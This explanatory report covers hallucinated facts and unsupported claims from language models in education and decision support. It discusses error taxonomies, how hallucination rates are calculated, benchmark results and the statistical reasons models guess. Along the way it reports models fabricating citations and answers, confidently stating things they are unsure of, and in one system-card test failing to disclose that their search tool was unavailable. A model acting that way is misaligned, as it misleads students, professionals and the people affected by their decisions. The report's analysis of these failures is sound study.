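# Unsubstantiated Claims and Hallucinated Facts from Language Models in Education and Decision Support

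## What are hallucinated facts, unsubstantiated claims and epistemic integrity?

A large language model ("model" for short) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Students ask them to explain a chapter, physicians ask about a drug, and lawyers ask for case law. Much of what the models write in reply is true, but some is false, and the false parts are usually just as fluent and confident as the true ones.

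A hallucinated fact is a plausible but false statement of fact that a model produces, such as a wrong date, an event that never happened or a book that does not exist. The term is borrowed loosely from psychology, but as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the error has little to do with seeing things that are not there. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

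An unsubstantiated claim is a statement that neither the model's answer nor the sources it cites adequately support. It may well be true, but a reader who has only the answer cannot tell whether it is.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. For a language model, these examples include textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. The model's task is always to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, as Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) explain in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called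 parameters or weights. To write an answer, the finished model computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

To predict text well, a language model has to learn a great deal about the world. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. If a date appears beside a treaty's name in thousands of documents, the model will give that date a high probability, but training doesn't record which documents it came from or how reliable they were.

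Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable model. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may follow human preferences or, where the task allows, an automatic check, as in mathematics and computer code. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which helps a good deal with hard problems. Developers can reward good citation too. But neither predicting text nor rewarding answers that people like requires a source for each statement, and the intermediate steps are more text produced by the same process.

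Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a private collection, and giving them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. The reader may then get a link to a real page. But the model still composes the answer token by token, so a sentence can contradict the page it cites or add claims that aren't on it (researchers call this a faithfulness error). The page itself may also be wrong.

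*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems have no internal mechanism for reference or verification, so plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. That is probably an overstatement. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's internal activity carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. The network therefore tracks reliability at least partly, but its wording may not reflect those signals, and readers may not be able to see them.

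### Truth and support are separate questions

Suppose a student asks a chatbot when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly found lands across the Atlantic between them. The correct answer is 1494. The chatbot might reply in four ways.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | (a) "1494", with a link to a published text of the treaty that carries the date | (b) "1494", with a reference to a journal article that does not exist |
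| **False** | (c) "1493", copied faithfully from a study website that has the date wrong | (d) "1492", with no source at all |

A fact-checker who looks up the date in an encyclopedia would pass both answers that say 1494 and fail the other two. The checker would miss the invented article in one of the passing answers, because the date beside it is right. Yet the student has no better reason to believe that answer than to believe the one that says 1492, and may copy the invented reference into an essay.

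A fact-checker who also looks up the reference is already checking support, and even that doesn't always help. The chatbot might have cited a real article on Portuguese navigation that never mentions the date, in which case the claim is unsupported even though the date is right and the article exists. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, say a checker has to find out whether the cited material can be located, whether it applies to the question, and whether it backs the statement. A citation can pass either of the first two checks and still fail the third.

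The date copied from the study website fits its cell least well. The answer matches its source, which gives 1493. (Whoever wrote the page presumably confused the treaty with the papal bull of the year before, which drew a similar line.) But the strength of that support depends on the quality of the website, and a poor enough source doesn't adequately support a claim. Whether the date counts as a hallucination is also open to dispute. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, which includes the wrong date, but they note that the term is also commonly defined as text that isn't grounded in the training data or the user's request. Under that definition, a faithful copy of a bad page isn't a hallucination. The student can at least open the source, and might notice that it has no named author and that other pages give a different date.

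Measurements also show the gap between truth and support. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about residential tenancy law in New South Wales, Australia, and reserved 300 for testing. They used these to test five versions of a question-answering system, all using the same model. The simplest version answered from retrieved material without further checks. The fullest version checked that the material fitted the jurisdiction and type of tenancy, compared statements with the cited evidence, and could decline to answer. Two legal experts graded the responses independently.

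Accuracy rose only from 82.3% in the simplest version of the system to 84.0% in the fullest, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of important claims fully supported by their cited evidence rose from 70.2% to 92.0%. Two of the versions in between differed only in whether the system checked its statements against the citations. Both had an accuracy of 83.7%, but support was 91.2% with the check and 84.5% without it.

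Liang and colleagues also counted a response as trustworthy only if it met every requirement for that question and contained no serious error. The simplest version of the system met this standard 58.7% of the time. Since 82.3% of its answers were correct, at least 23.6% of its responses must have been correct but not trustworthy. Some of these failed for reasons other than invented support, such as answering when the system should have asked for a missing fact. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and by now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current systems perform. They show only that a system can score much lower on trustworthiness than on correctness.

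### What "epistemic integrity" means

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge. In this report, an answer has epistemic integrity when it states claims only as strongly as their support allows and users can check that support. Of the four answers about the treaty, only the one that links to the treaty's text clearly meets this standard.

Philosophers of science were using the term "epistemic integrity" before chatbots were common. *The epistemic integrity of scientific research*, by De Winter and Kosolosky, defines it in terms of deceptiveness. A statement is deceptive to a listener if the speaker presents it as true and either it is false or the listener legitimately infers something false from it. The more deceptive the statements a practice produces, the lower its epistemic integrity. Their standard example is a scientist who fabricates data and announces, on that basis, that a drug does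 not raise the risk of heart failure. Even if the drug is safe, the announcement is deceptive because people will reasonably but falsely infer that research has shown it to be safe.

This also applies to the correct date with the invented article. The student reasonably but wrongly infers that a historian published the date in that journal. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive, so it can be applied to software.

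*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the second half of the definition, that users can check the support. It argues that accurate output can still fail the person who uses it, and that citations alone don't fix this. Users also need to see whether a source backs the specific claim and why the system selected it, and they need a way to challenge the result. On this view, a system can be accurate and still overstate its certainty, or be inaccurate and still meet its obligation to users by flagging the output as unverified. The argument is philosophical, with worked cases, and Karnatak and colleagues say they offer no validated way to score a system against their account.

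Other authors use the term "epistemic integrity" differently. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) uses it more narrowly, for the match between a model's internal certainty (the probability it assigns to its answer) and its assertiveness (how certain the wording sounds). A model might assign a very high probability to 1493 because many bad websites repeat it. A firm "1493" would then match the model's certainty but rest on poor evidence. *Knowledization* (2026) is closer to the sense used here, since it treats epistemic integrity as something to measure claim by claim and considers each claim's support, attribution and origin separately.

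"Epistemic integrity" also has a much broader use. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, by Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, concerns the integrity of collective knowledge and of the processes by which people acquire, assess and trust information. *When AI threatens knowledge*, a Goethe-Institut essay on higher education, describes a threat to "the epistemic integrity of the university itself". Here the term refers to the soundness of a whole society's or institution's ways of knowing, rather than a property of answers. Bad answers could plausibly damage those ways of knowing, but showing that they do requires a separate argument.

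### Why education and decision support are the test cases

People depend on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts because, as Marchal and colleagues put it, no individual has the time or the means to master every subject. They often cope by judging the source or noticing that a claim conflicts with something they already know, but two groups of users can't count on being able to do either.

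A student who asks a language model for the date of a treaty doesn't know the date, and so can't see that 1492 is wrong. In the background to their review of 70 empirical studies of language models in education, Delikoura and colleagues warn that students may mistake fluency for reliability, especially when they lack the skills to tell authoritative information from information that only sounds authoritative. Students are also supposed to learn how people establish a date, which a correct answer alone doesn't teach them, and neither does an invented article.

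Decision support means using a model's output as advice to a person who makes the decision, such as a physician, a lawyer or an official. These professionals are often able to judge the answer, but they may not have the time or think to do so, and someone else bears the consequences. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a model had made up. The lawyers had the training to discover this, and their client's case was at stake.

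### Over-reliance, calibration and abstention

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Medical researchers usually use the term automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to the underlying tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling. A tired, busy doctor may distrust the software but still follow its advice.

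The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By this definition, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system isn't relying on it appropriately, even though they get good results.

All these definitions depend on whether the output is correct, so they miss the same problems that a fact-checker misses. A student who accepts "1494" along with the invented article has accepted a correct date, so an experiment that scores only the date would record no over-reliance. Karnatak and colleagues point out more generally that a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence or because a confident presentation encouraged it, and that counting correct decisions doesn't distinguish between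 these cases.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. In symbols, a model is well calibrated if

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every level of confidence *p*. If it gives a hundred dates with 80% confidence each, about eighty should be right. This is a property of many answers taken together, and it can't say whether a particular date is among the eighty or the twenty. It also concerns truth alone, so a perfectly calibrated model could still give no sources whatever. In practice most users never see a percentage. They see wording, and wording can mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, and found only a weak relation between how assertive the explanations sounded and the model's internal certainty.

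Abstention means declining to answer a question because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Liang and colleagues treat it as one of several alternatives to a direct answer. A system should abstain when the available information can't support a reliable reply, ask for clarification when a decisive fact is missing, and refer the user to a person when the situation calls for more than an automated explanation. If the student had asked for the date of "the Treaty of Paris", the system should have asked which one, since treaties of that name were signed in 1763, 1783, 1856 and 1898, among other years. Evaluations should measure abstention as well as accuracy, because a model can easily abstain too often. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it would not help the student.

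## What kinds of false and unsupported claims do language models make, and how often?

A wrong date is a simple error that anyone with an encyclopedia can find. Other errors only show up when a reader compares the answer with a particular document, and some involve no false statement at all. Suppose a student uploads a news article that says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a senator thinks the approval came too late. The student asks a model for a summary, then asks it further questions.

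### Eight types of error

| Type | What the model writes | Could it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the document | "The FDA rejected the vaccine." | Only if the article is wrong |
| Addition to the document | "Merck makes the vaccine", which isn't in the article | Yes, and it is |
| False statement about the world | "Scientists first identified Ebola in 1986." (They did so in 1976.) | No |
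| Invented reference | A trial report in a real journal, with plausible authors and page numbers, that doesn't exist | The finding might be, but the reference is false |
| Merged facts | "Scientists discovered Ebola in 1967, when laboratory workers in Marburg fell ill." (Those workers had the related Marburg virus.) | No, although the outbreak was real |
| Opinion restated as fact | "The approval came too late." | Perhaps, but it is the senator's opinion |
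| One reading of an ambiguous term | "Yes, the vaccine is safe." | On some meanings of "safe" |
| Analysis of a document the model never received | A summary of the article, although the upload failed | Only by luck |

Whether an addition counts as an error depends on the request. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into 11 types and trains models to detect them. It classifies unsupported additions as "baseless information" only when the task requires the model to keep to the document. The sentence about Merck is therefore an error in a summary, though it would be useful if the user had asked "What else should I know?"

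Xu and colleagues also count omissions, which the table leaves out because the model writes nothing wrong. If the summary omits the article's statement that the approval covers only adults, every sentence in the summary may still be true and supported. But a parent who reads it could wrongly conclude that the approval covers children.

False claims that combine real facts are harder to catch than plain mistakes. A student who searches for "1967" and "Marburg" will find many reliable pages about a real outbreak and may take them as confirmation of the false claim. Invented references are easier to expose because a search for the title finds nothing. But people often don't search, and such references have reached court filings and published papers.

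The question about safety may have no single right answer, because "safe" could mean that healthy adults rarely have serious side effects, or that a pregnant woman can have the injection without worry. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it ambiguity collapse when a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. The definition includes vague terms such as "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height, and excludes words that have only one correct sense in context.

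An Iowa law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts", and in 2023 a school district there used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. A librarian would have to decide whether the phrase covers a passing reference in a novel, and a parent or author could dispute the decision. When a model answers only yes or no, its answer doesn't show that the question required a judgment.

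Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish models from the people and institutions that routinely settle ambiguous terms. They argue that a model applies its reading of a term to a great many users at once, that users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and that courts and medical bodies at least have identifiable authors and procedures for challenging their decisions. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and object only where the choice does harm.

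Gur-Arieh and colleagues also give a less convincing example, in which a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot was asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* and answered that it stood for "my hope to reunite with Daisy". They object that the chatbot presented one reading of an open symbol as settled. But the word "my" suggests that the chatbot was playing Gatsby, who could reasonably have a single view of what the light means. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no rate for this kind of error. Such a rate would be hard to measure with ordinary tests, because an answer key requires questions that have one right answer.

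When the upload fails, everything the model writes about "the article" is unsupported. Some of it may still be right, because the model can infer the subject from the file name or the student's question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test for a similar failure. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI measures how often the model's final message doesn't disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior, so ordinary users may see less of it.

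### Two standard ways to divide them

Researchers usually classify hallucinations in one of two ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes both. The first separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the model's input, from extrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the training data or reality. The second distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world.

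In clear cases the two divisions look the same. The claim that the FDA rejected the vaccine, which is Cossio's own example, is both intrinsic and a faithfulness error. The claim that scientists identified Ebola in 1986 is both extrinsic and a factuality error. The divisions differ on the sentence about Merck. It isn't intrinsic, because it doesn't contradict the article, and it isn't extrinsic by this definition, because it is true. But in a summary it is still a faithfulness error, because it goes beyond the article.

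The categories also overlap. Cossio counts contradictions within an answer as intrinsic, even though an answer that gives two different dates for one event must also contain a false statement about the world. An answer can also be faithful but false, like the treaty date copied from a bad website, or true but unfaithful, like a summary that silently corrects a mistake in the article.

The senator's opinion that an approval came "too late" is hard to classify under either scheme. The model didn't invent the judgment, because it comes from the article, and nobody can look up whether an approval came too late. The model's error is that it leaves out whose opinion this is.

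Even people who define types of error don't always agree on how to apply the definitions. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert errors of known types into correct answers. Pairs of the researchers then independently judged whether each test example fitted its type and met the other criteria, and they agreed about 81% of the time.

They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 90,000 examples. In their own test, it correctly judged whether an answer contained an error 89% of the time, and it gave the correct label, including "no hallucination", 83% of the time. But it did badly on false statements about the world, with F1 scores of only 36 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for merged or misinterpreted ones. F1 combines the share of errors that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model often passed these false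 statements as correct because it lacked the background knowledge to detect the errors.

That result is a practical reason to keep the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, despite its gaps. Someone who has the article can find a contradiction by reading it, but needs outside knowledge to see that 1986 is wrong.

### Which errors appear when models work from documents

The test examples in *HAD* contain errors that researchers inserted, so they don't show which types are common in real use. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) examined the errors that tools make in a task a journalist might set. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked three tools five questions about the topic. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a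 ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony and page numbers.

Hagar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, and ChatGPT running GPT-5, in July and August 2025, so these are now old models. Each tool answered with 10, 100 and 300 documents to draw on, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. This gave 15 responses each from Gemini and NotebookLM, and 10 from ChatGPT. One of the three authors checked every response sentence by sentence.

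Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both Gemini (6 of 15) and ChatGPT (4 of 10), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15), which retrieves passages from the uploaded documents and cites them. (The paper's text swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but only ChatGPT had ten responses.) The responses with hallucinations averaged 4 errors each for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, or 36 errors in total.

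Half of the errors were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and five were "alarming". In one of those five, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

Most of the errors were overconfident interpretations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience", or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", when nothing in the documents supported this. The tools also presented opinions as facts, restating a senator's view at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers. Some answers hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

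Hagar and colleagues found several fabricated quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym, so their conclusion that the models invent interpretations rather than facts is a little too generous. Still, their study gives readers good reason to check more than names and numbers, including who made a claim and whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic.

The comparison between tools is much weaker evidence. Hagar and colleagues recommend tools that enforce citation, partly because NotebookLM did best, but with so few responses, the gap could be due to chance. Five of the ten faulty responses from ChatGPT and Gemini came from one question, which asked for a comparison between a Supreme Court opinion and a *Washington Post* article about the case. They gave faulty responses to it at every document count. The tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents,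 so the study can't isolate the effect of citations. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

### Degrees of support

A checker who asks only whether a sentence is "grounded" in a document might pass the senator's opinion, because the article contains it. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no label with a description of how the document supports the sentence.

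In one test, four commercial systems were given part of a quarterly report from an imaginary company, Acme, and asked for its revenue in that quarter. The report put total revenue at $847.2 million. One system gave only the figure, another quoted some of the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased the sentence as a statement about "revenue", without saying that it assumed the user meant total revenue. All four answers would pass a yes-or-no check.

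In their notation, *S* is the model's statement, *D* is one or more source documents, and the task is to choose a relation *R*(*S*, *D*) from a fixed list. The list includes direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an extra assumption. Suppose the source is "The cat sat on the mat." An answer that repeats the sentence is a quotation, and "It sat on the mat" is a partial paraphrase. "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction. "An animal sat on the mat" is also a deduction, but it needs the assumption that a cat is an animal.

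Nobody would argue about the cat, but if the user asks "Is Acme doing well?", no sentence in the report settles the question. The answer depends on what counts as doing well and which figures are relevant, and two careful analysts might disagree. The word "safe" in the vaccine example raises a similar problem. Labeling the answer as an interpretation would at least warn the reader that it depends on a chosen standard.

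Earlier schemes with more than two labels mostly subdivide the failures. For example, AttrScore, which Sarkar and colleagues cite, separates extrapolatory statements, which add to the source, from contradictory ones, but labels all supported statements "attributable". Sarkar and colleagues want to subdivide the supported statements so that readers with little time can focus on the inferences and only glance at the quotations.

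So far this is a research plan. Sarkar and colleagues have no final list of relations and haven't tested whether readers benefit from one. They want to keep only distinctions that trained annotators can apply reliably and that matter to readers. They acknowledge that almost any inference rests on an unstated premise, so the category for extra assumptions could cover most of the others. They also leave open how to divide a long sentence into statements, and what to do when the evidence is spread over several documents that disagree. The *HAD* annotators disagreed about roughly one example in five, so consistent labels for finer distinctions will probably be hard to get.

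### How to calculate a hallucination rate

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15. Its hallucination rate could be any of three figures, depending on the denominator. With *C* for correct answers, *W* for wrong answers and *A* for abstentions:

- **Share of all questions:** *W* / (*C* + *W* + *A*) = 25/100 = 25%
- **Share of answers given:** *W* / (*C* + *W*) = 25/85 ≈ 29%
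- **Share of questions not answered correctly:** *W* / (*W* + *A*) = 25/40 = 62.5%

To judge whether to believe a model's answer, a student needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. A different measure, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, shows how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. This second measure is useful, but it can rise when a model gets better. If a newer model gets 80 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5, about 16% of the answers it gives are wrong (15 of 95), but it scores 75% on the second measure (15 of 20).

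| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 25 / 15 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 29% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 62.5% | 75% |

The newer model makes ten fewer errors, and most people would prefer it, but someone writing a headline from the last row would report that it hallucinates more.

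For longer answers, a tester also has to decide what to count. A rate per response depends heavily on length. If each statement has a probability *q* of being wrong, and errors are independent, a response with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of a model's statements are false and errors are independent, about 33% of its 40-statement responses will contain at least one error. In practice, errors aren't independent. The 36 errors in the journalism study fell in only 12 responses, so they were much more clustered than independence would predict.

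In the study by Hagar and colleagues, moderate and alarming errors together made up 64% of all 36 errors. The paper describes this figure as the share of responses with hallucinations that introduced factual inaccuracies or tangents, but it doesn't give the corresponding share of responses.

The choice of questions affects the rate at least as much as the formula does. Testers often pick difficult questions because easy ones no longer separate good models from poor ones, so a rate from such a test can't be applied to everyday use. These formulas also don't measure whether a model's claims are supported.

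### Rates for late-2026 models

Some of the newest independent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and business. Models answer from memory, without web search. In October 2026 the company launched a new version without the questions that had become too easy.

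Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy as a share of all questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, which include partly correct answers and abstentions. It also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest net score. At its maximum setting, it got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. That is about 13% of the answers it gave, or somewhat more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Someone who saw only the last figure might think the model was wrong more often than right.

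Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Because this rate is calculated over no more than the whole test, these models gave wrong answers to no more than about 4% of all questions, roughly a third of the share for Claude Fable 5.2. They also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which holds the top three places for accuracy. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, so a physician checking a dose might reasonably choose differently from a student preparing for a quiz.

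LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next in the list at 8%. In the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate of all, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A low rate means that a model rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but the answers it does give may still be unreliable. For example, a small model that got 5 questions in 100 right and had a hallucination rate of 8% would give about eight wrong answers, more than its correct ones.

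The same denominator makes the change between two earlier Claude models look large. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that the newer model gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions and the older one to 22.0%. The nine-point rise therefore corresponds to fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions, and the extra correct answers offset these in the net score.

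In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

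An earlier model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, was far more cautious on ECLeKTic, a set of multilingual questions that is also closed-book. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, it answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and replied that it was unsure on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it answered about a third of the questions correctly. The summary calls this "well-calibrated", but a high rate of abstention isn't calibration. About 27% of the answers the model did give were wrong.

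The table below gives these results in the same three forms. Most of the figures are calculated from the published ones, and the share of answers given excludes partly correct answers. Results from different question sets aren't directly comparable.

| Model and test | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% | Off |
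| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1 | 23.8% | about 26% | 72.6% | Off |
| Claude Fable 5, AA-Omniscience v1 | 22.0% | about 25% | 63.6% | Off |
| Claude Mythos Preview, ECLeKTic | 12.1% | about 27% | about 18% | Off |

The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably real. Fable 5.2 did much better on the newer version of AA-Omniscience than Fable 5.1 did on the original, even though the newer version lacks the easiest questions and most models score lower on it.

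OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how many responses contain any factual error and how often the model repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. It warns that these conversations are especially prone to error, so the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use. It doesn't state whether search was on. The comparison may also favor GPT-6 Astra if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test would then include cases that Sol is already known to get wrong.

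Error rates also don't measure how confident the answers sound. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A test that counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions gives such a guess full marks if it happens to be right. It also penalizes a hedged wrong answer as much as a firm one, although a reader would be much more likely to check the hedged one.

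These figures measure what models remember and how readily they guess. None comes from a model known to have had web search, which many people now use with their chatbots. The figures are a poor guide to the errors of interpretation in the journalism study, where the tools had the documents and still made claims that went beyond them. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey comes closer to that kind of work. It has 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and graders check the model's output against the source documents. Output that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

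## Why do language models assert what they cannot support?

Chatbots often make up an answer when they lack one. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a request for more context.

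The journal version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that pre-training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that later stages of development fail to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint.

### Generating true statements is harder than recognizing them

If a model wrote only true statements, anyone who could see its probabilities could use it as a fact-checker, because it would give true statements some probability and false ones none. So a model whose probabilities are a poor guide to what is true will also write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea for base models, which have finished pre-training but not post-training.

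The analysis divides all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The training data follow a probability distribution *p* and are generously assumed to contain no errors. The base model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.

Next comes a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the items are drawn from the training data, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from *E*. The model serves as a classifier: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is *err*ᵢᵢᵥ. The theorem is

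*err* ≥ 2 · *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, and *A* is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|.

The factor of 2 comes from the falsehoods that the classifier accepts. The classifier accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so each one accepted adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

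If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement a low probability. The total probability of all such low-probability texts is about the same under the model as in the training data, differing by δ. True statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so falsehoods must account for the rest.

Both of the subtracted terms are usually small. There are far more ways to get a birthday wrong than right, so |*V*|/|*E*| is close to zero. The term δ measures miscalibration in a weak sense, like the gap between a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain and the share of days on which it rains. Pre-training tends to make δ small because, whenever it isn't zero, rescaling some probabilities would improve the model's predictions of its training text.

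When a model answers questions, the theorem replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.5%. If the classifier got 10% of items wrong and δ were 1%, the base model would give a false answer at least about 18.5% of the time.

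### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

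A model's training data might contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Albert Einstein's would appear thousands of times, but 20 million of the statements might be about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate would then be 20%.

Those 20 million birthdays at least appeared in the training data. The errors come mainly from people whose birthdays did not, and the singleton rate estimates how many of those people there are. Alan Turing devised the method. If things that turned up only once make up a fifth of a sample, about a fifth of what turns up next will be new. So if later questions resemble the training data, about one in five will be about a person whose birthday was not in it. A calibrated base model will still give a date about as often as the training text would, and that date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

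The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability for *N* training examples, is

*err* ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues' shorter version, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, leaves out these corrections. They matter for smaller collections: with a million examples, the guaranteed floor is only about 8%. But a calibrated model can't do much worse than it has to, either, since the paper also gives a method that keeps errors to about 20% in this example.

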